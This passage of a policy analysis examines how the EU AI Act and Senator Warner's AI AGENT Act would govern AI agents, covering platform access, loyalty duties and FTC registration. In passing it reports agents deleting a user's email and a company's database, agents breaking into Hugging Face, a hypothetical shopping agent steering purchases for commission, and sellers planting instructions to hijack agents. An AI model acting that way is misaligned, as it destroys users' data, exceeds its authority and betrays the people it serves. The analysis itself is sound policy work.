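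The delay gives the Commission time to finish its guidance. It consulted on the draft classification guidelines until 23 July 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on dividing responsibility between companies. These matter more for agents because so many run on another company's model.

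### Whether the Act can be made to fit

One large advantage of classifying agents by purpose is that legislators don't have to foresee how an agent will do its task. The retailer's agent has the purpose of screening applicants whether it uses a CV database, a browser or a program it has just written. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) tells providers to ask what customers will use an agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. Those questions are easier to answer than which of several thousand websites the agent will visit.

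Guidance can also fix some of the faults that Gardhouse and colleagues find. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons called the rule that linked components count as one system "a particularly helpful signal" for agents. The Commission could likewise say that a new tool requires a new risk assessment, or that effective oversight of a screening agent includes checking some of the people it rejected. Neither would need a new law, because the Act already requires continuous risk management and effective oversight.

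The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. It could add another kind of employment decision, but covering an agent that controls its owner's computer would require new legislation unless the agent also served a listed purpose. The Act also puts no duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so Summer Yue would have had none when OpenClaw deleted her email. It is unclear how far the Act would apply to the volunteers who gave the software away.

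The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model or system reaches the market. OpenAI never planned to release the main model behind the July break-in, so its tests might have fallen outside the Act even if it had run them in the EU. A regulator could argue that using a system internally puts it into service, but a test of hacking ability looks much more like the research the exemption was meant to protect.

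## The AI AGENT Act in the US Senate

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that make and use agents, but it doesn't help customers when a shop refuses their agents. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wants American law to impose duties on companies and help these customers. His AI AGENT Act would require the largest online platforms to admit any agent a customer chooses, if the agent serves the customer faithfully and its provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

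Warner's main aim is competition, as suggested by the bill's full title, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. In *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), a speech his office published, he argued that markets suffer when a few technology companies become gatekeepers. He wants Americans to choose which services act for them online.

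### From draft to bill

Warner published a discussion draft of the bill on 29 June 2026 and invited comments. He introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the bill as S. 5051, with Warner as the only sponsor.

The text seems to have changed little in those three weeks. The official record of the introduced bill, the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), gives the same title, length and cited statutes as the draft. In July, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) described the bill in nearly the same words as his June summary. Smaller changes are possible, particularly to a 14-day deadline that the draft left in brackets as undecided.

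S. 5051 is pending before the Senate's commerce committee, according to the latest account, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, favours "light-touch" regulation of AI (Roll Call, 2025). In late September, Warner tried to pass a different AI bill by unanimous consent, but Cruz objected, which was enough to block it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). S. 5051 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, although a senator could reintroduce it.

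### Which agents and which platforms

The US Senate draft covers "custodial user agents", which it defines as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on her behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The definition doesn't mention language models, so a simple program that reorders coffee every month could qualify.

A platform is large if it offers a consumer service, such as retail, social media, personal finance or AI, and had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Amazon would almost certainly qualify. The most popular chatbots might too, and their developers would then have to admit other companies' agents. It is less clear whether a person with a free account counts as a customer or subscriber, though the draft is plainly intended to cover social media.

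A user could have an agent manage her purchases, posts, account settings and other dealings with the platform. The agent would get exactly the access she has.

Suppose Yangtze, the shop that sold Marla her phonograph, has 60 million American customers. The Act would require it to maintain an interface through which Orion can shop for her, explain to Orion's provider how the interface works, and give notice of changes. If Yangtze had its own shopping agent, it would have to give Orion functionally equivalent access. Yangtze could not change the interface or its terms of use to unreasonably shut out rivals.

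Yangtze could charge a fee for unusually heavy use. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The fee would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and Orion's provider could ask the FTC to review it.

### When a platform may refuse

The draft lists three grounds on which Yangtze could refuse Orion:

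- Orion's provider has not registered with the FTC.
- Orion repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity.
- Marla has withdrawn her consent.

A separate provision lets Yangtze refuse Orion for security or privacy reasons, but requires more steps. Yangtze would first have to file its standards with the FTC, which would publish them. If it refused Orion, it would have to give Orion's provider its reasons and send the FTC a report, which would also become public except for personal and business secrets. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem, during which Yangtze could keep Orion out. On appeal, the FTC could order access if it found the refusal arbitrary or unsupported by the information Yangtze had submitted.

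A company like Amazon can now try to block a competitor's agent for any reason. Under these rules, it could still cite security, but it would have to do so publicly, and an outside body could overrule it. However, the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, and a start-up shut out of a store as large as Amazon for six months might go out of business before it won.

### Loyalty that no contract can waive

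In return for access, Orion would owe Marla duties like those of a lawyer or a trustee. It would have to protect her data and use it only to provide the service, so it could not sell the data or use it to build an advertising profile. It would also have to follow her directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm to her, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

Orion also could not benefit at Marla's expense, such as by choosing a more expensive phonograph to earn a commission. Warner's office says that commissions could be acceptable if the agent still put the customer first, for example if the cheapest shop happened to pay one. The draft forbids benefits to the agent, which is software, but a court would presumably read this to include the company that collects the money.

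Under the draft, no contract, terms of service or consent could waive or limit the duties. This would prevent companies from writing exceptions into terms of service that few customers read, as they often do with such duties. The drawback is that customers could not agree to provide their shopping data instead of paying for an agent, even if they would happily do so. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

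Orion would owe these duties only to its user, so the draft does not meet Kolt's demand that agents also consider outsiders, such as the gym members who lost their places.

The consent rules could be more useful day to day. A user must have an easy way to withdraw an agent's authority, and the platform must be notified promptly. With an interface like this, Summer Yue could have cut off her agent's access to her mailbox from her phone. Orion would also need Marla's specific permission to hand her task to another company's agent, which would then owe her the same duties.

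The Act would require an AI agent to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to its user on request. The user could also tell the agent to delete those records, which would protect the user's privacy but also let a fraudster who used an agent erase the evidence.

### Whether registration is compulsory

Summaries of the bill differ on whether providers must register. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) says that providers must register before their agents can represent a user. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the FTC could only remove providers that fail its standards from its list, not bar platforms from using them, which suggests the registry is a voluntary seal of approval.

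The draft requires any provider whose agents use a large platform's agent interface to register. CyberScoop is partly right, because a platform "may" refuse an unregistered agent but does not have to. The agent's provider would still break the law by using the interface, and the FTC could seek penalties.

The duty does not cover other ways of reaching a platform. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser and act as the user. Perplexity's Comet works this way, so it could apparently stay unregistered.

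| How the agent reaches the service | Must its provider register? | Can the service refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent interface of a large platform | Yes | Only on the grounds in the bill |
| Large platform's ordinary pages, through the user's browser | Apparently not | The bill does not settle this |
| Site below the 50 million threshold | No | The bill does not apply |

Developers could thus accept duties in exchange for guaranteed access, or avoid the duties and have no guarantee of access. Many honest developers would probably register, since an agent that identifies itself to Amazon at present may be blocked. The number who registered would depend partly on how well platforms could detect agents that stayed in the browser.

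Someone who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider, so an OpenClaw owner would have to register before her agent could use Yangtze's interface. OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new "claws" a week in July. If only 1% of them led to a registration, the FTC and its certifiers would receive 45,000 registrations a week, or more than a million every six months. The duties also make little sense for these owners, because each would have to ensure that her own agent is loyal to her.

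### One agent from registration to removal

The search company that operates Orion might register simply by declaring that it meets the duties, because the draft allows the FTC to accept such declarations. The FTC or an independent certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't require the company to wait for the result, so Orion could apparently start shopping at once. Warner's office says registration would keep out malicious apps like the one behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, but a similar app could operate for nearly six months before anyone examined it.

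If a certifier approved Orion, the FTC would have to presume that Orion met its duties unless there was evidence to the contrary. No single provider or platform could own the certifier or supply most of its revenue, but three providers could each supply a third, and the certifier would still have reason to please them. TRUSTe certified privacy policies it had not checked, which suggests that the FTC would have to watch the certifiers closely.

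Marla would then authorise Orion, and Yangtze would need proof that she had. The draft gives NIST 180 days to identify open technical standards for this, or to publish model standards if there are none. The standards would cover limited and revocable credentials, checks on an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation, and records for auditors. The signed tokens that Kasselman and colleagues describe would provide much of this. But NIST's separate project on agent identity was still at the planning stage in November, so the 180-day deadline looks optimistic.

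Suppose a year later the search company changes Orion to favour shops that pay commission. Marla discovers she overpaid, asks for the records and complains to the FTC. The draft is inconsistent about what the FTC would have to prove. One provision lets the FTC remove a provider if any of the provider's agents has violated a duty, while another holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. Warner's office describes removal as a penalty for repeat violations.

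If the FTC removed the search company from the register, Yangtze and every other large platform could shut out Orion and the company's other agents. All of Orion's customers would then lose it, so the FTC might hesitate to remove a popular provider. A one-person provider might register again under a new name unless the FTC checked who was registering.

The FTC could also seek a fine, and the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation. In 2025 the maximum for knowingly breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation. If Orion had cheated 10,000 customers, the most a court could impose at that rate would be:

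```
10,000 users × $53,088 = about $531 million
```

Courts rarely go near the maximum, but a company could not treat such a fine as a minor expense.

The draft gives Marla no right to sue, so she would depend on the FTC to seek her money back. It also does not settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The bill would not determine whether the user was bound by the booking, or how the user, the hotel and the agent's provider should share the loss. It would set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing fraud, misuse and mistakes by agents from causing harm, but the group would consider only harm to businesses and the government.

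### Goodman's analysis

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Ellen Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers University, places the bill in a long line of American rules on access. She recounts that in 1968 the federal communications regulator required telephone monopolies to let customers attach their own equipment to the network. Later rules let customers keep their phone numbers when they switched companies. Both changes made it easier for new firms to compete.

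Warner has added duties of loyalty to the right of access because an AI agent, unlike a telephone from another manufacturer, could spend its user's money or work for someone else. Goodman notes that these duties would also apply to the platforms' own assistants. If a customer used Alexa to shop, Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa served the customer's interests and not Amazon's.

Goodman doubts that anyone can yet check this reliably. Providers cannot fully control what their agents do, and an agent's explanation of its reasoning may not show why it acted. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them.

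This is a serious problem for the duty of loyalty but a smaller one for record-keeping. The draft calls for a record of an agent's actions, and the software around a model can log every tool call regardless of the model's reasoning. If Orion's log included its search results, it would show that Orion found the $300 phonograph but bought the $350 one. It would not show whether Orion did so because of the commission or because it wrongly inferred that Marla preferred the other shop. Goodman also expects honest mistakes about a customer's wishes to be hard to distinguish from self-interest. A regulator could partly address this by comparing thousands of purchases, since honest mistakes should not consistently favour the shops that pay commission.

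She also worries that a president could press the FTC to remove a company he disliked from the registry. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. The independent certifiers would give that company some protection, because the FTC would have to overcome the presumption that a certified agent complies.

Goodman thinks the bill's focus on commerce will avoid the hardest arguments about free speech, since the Supreme Court has strongly signalled that the First Amendment protects how platforms moderate content. But the draft would also let agents manage a user's posts on social media. A large network could apparently no longer limit posting to people, and it might well challenge that requirement in court.

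### What platforms could object to

Large platforms would probably repeat Amazon's arguments against Comet, including that it poses a security risk. Davis Wright Tremaine also asks to what extent compulsory access would give attackers new ways into a platform.

However, agents already access platforms through pages built for people, where platforms have trouble recognising them. A separate interface with registered providers and revocable credentials could be safer if platforms could close it quickly in an emergency. The draft lets platforms refuse individual agents on security grounds but doesn't clearly let them close the whole interface.

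The threat to advertising is harder to answer. An agent that served only its user might ignore advertisements and compare prices. Platforms would then lose revenue, but protecting that revenue is a weak reason to deny customers a better way to shop. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to try to influence agents, and some might plant instructions that make an agent buy something its user never wanted.

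Europe's experience suggests that large platforms may resist working with competitors' services even when the law requires it. Goodman points out that the EU's Digital Markets Act already requires some of them to do so, and that regulators have had difficulty enforcing this against Apple and Meta.

### Whether existing law is enough

Another objection is that the United States doesn't need a new law for agents. According to the news site Forkast, the FTC took this view in a policy statement in March 2026. If so, the FTC may see little need for the registry it would run. Paul Ohm made a similar argument to the Senate in September, though he still wanted a new law on strict liability.

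This view is fairly persuasive for the duty of loyalty. The FTC can already act against unfair and deceptive practices, so it could pursue a company that advertised an impartial shopping agent and secretly took commissions. The agency's case would be weaker if the company had clearly disclosed the commissions, and the ban on waivers would add protection in that situation.

Existing law offers much less help with access. The August ruling in Perplexity's favour did not require Amazon to admit anyone, and competition law probably would not either. Congress will probably have to pass a law if it wants customers to be able to use their own agents on the largest platforms.

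### Agents the bill would not reach

The draft bill offers access in exchange for registration, so it does little to control agents that do not need that access. A fraudster's agent could keep using ordinary web pages with stolen passwords. An OpenClaw agent that deletes the files on its owner's computer does not use a platform's interface. An agent with no owner could not qualify as a custodial user agent because no user would have authorised it, but the bill does not prohibit releasing one.

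The bill would also not cover agents outside consumer services, such as the one that deleted a company's database and backups in April. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the break-in at Hugging Face shows the value of the bill's security duties, records and registry. But the agents involved had no customers, so a duty of loyalty would not have applied, and they would not have been registered. The Stop Rogue AI Act's standards for finding and controlling agents on an organisation's own network come closer to addressing that problem.
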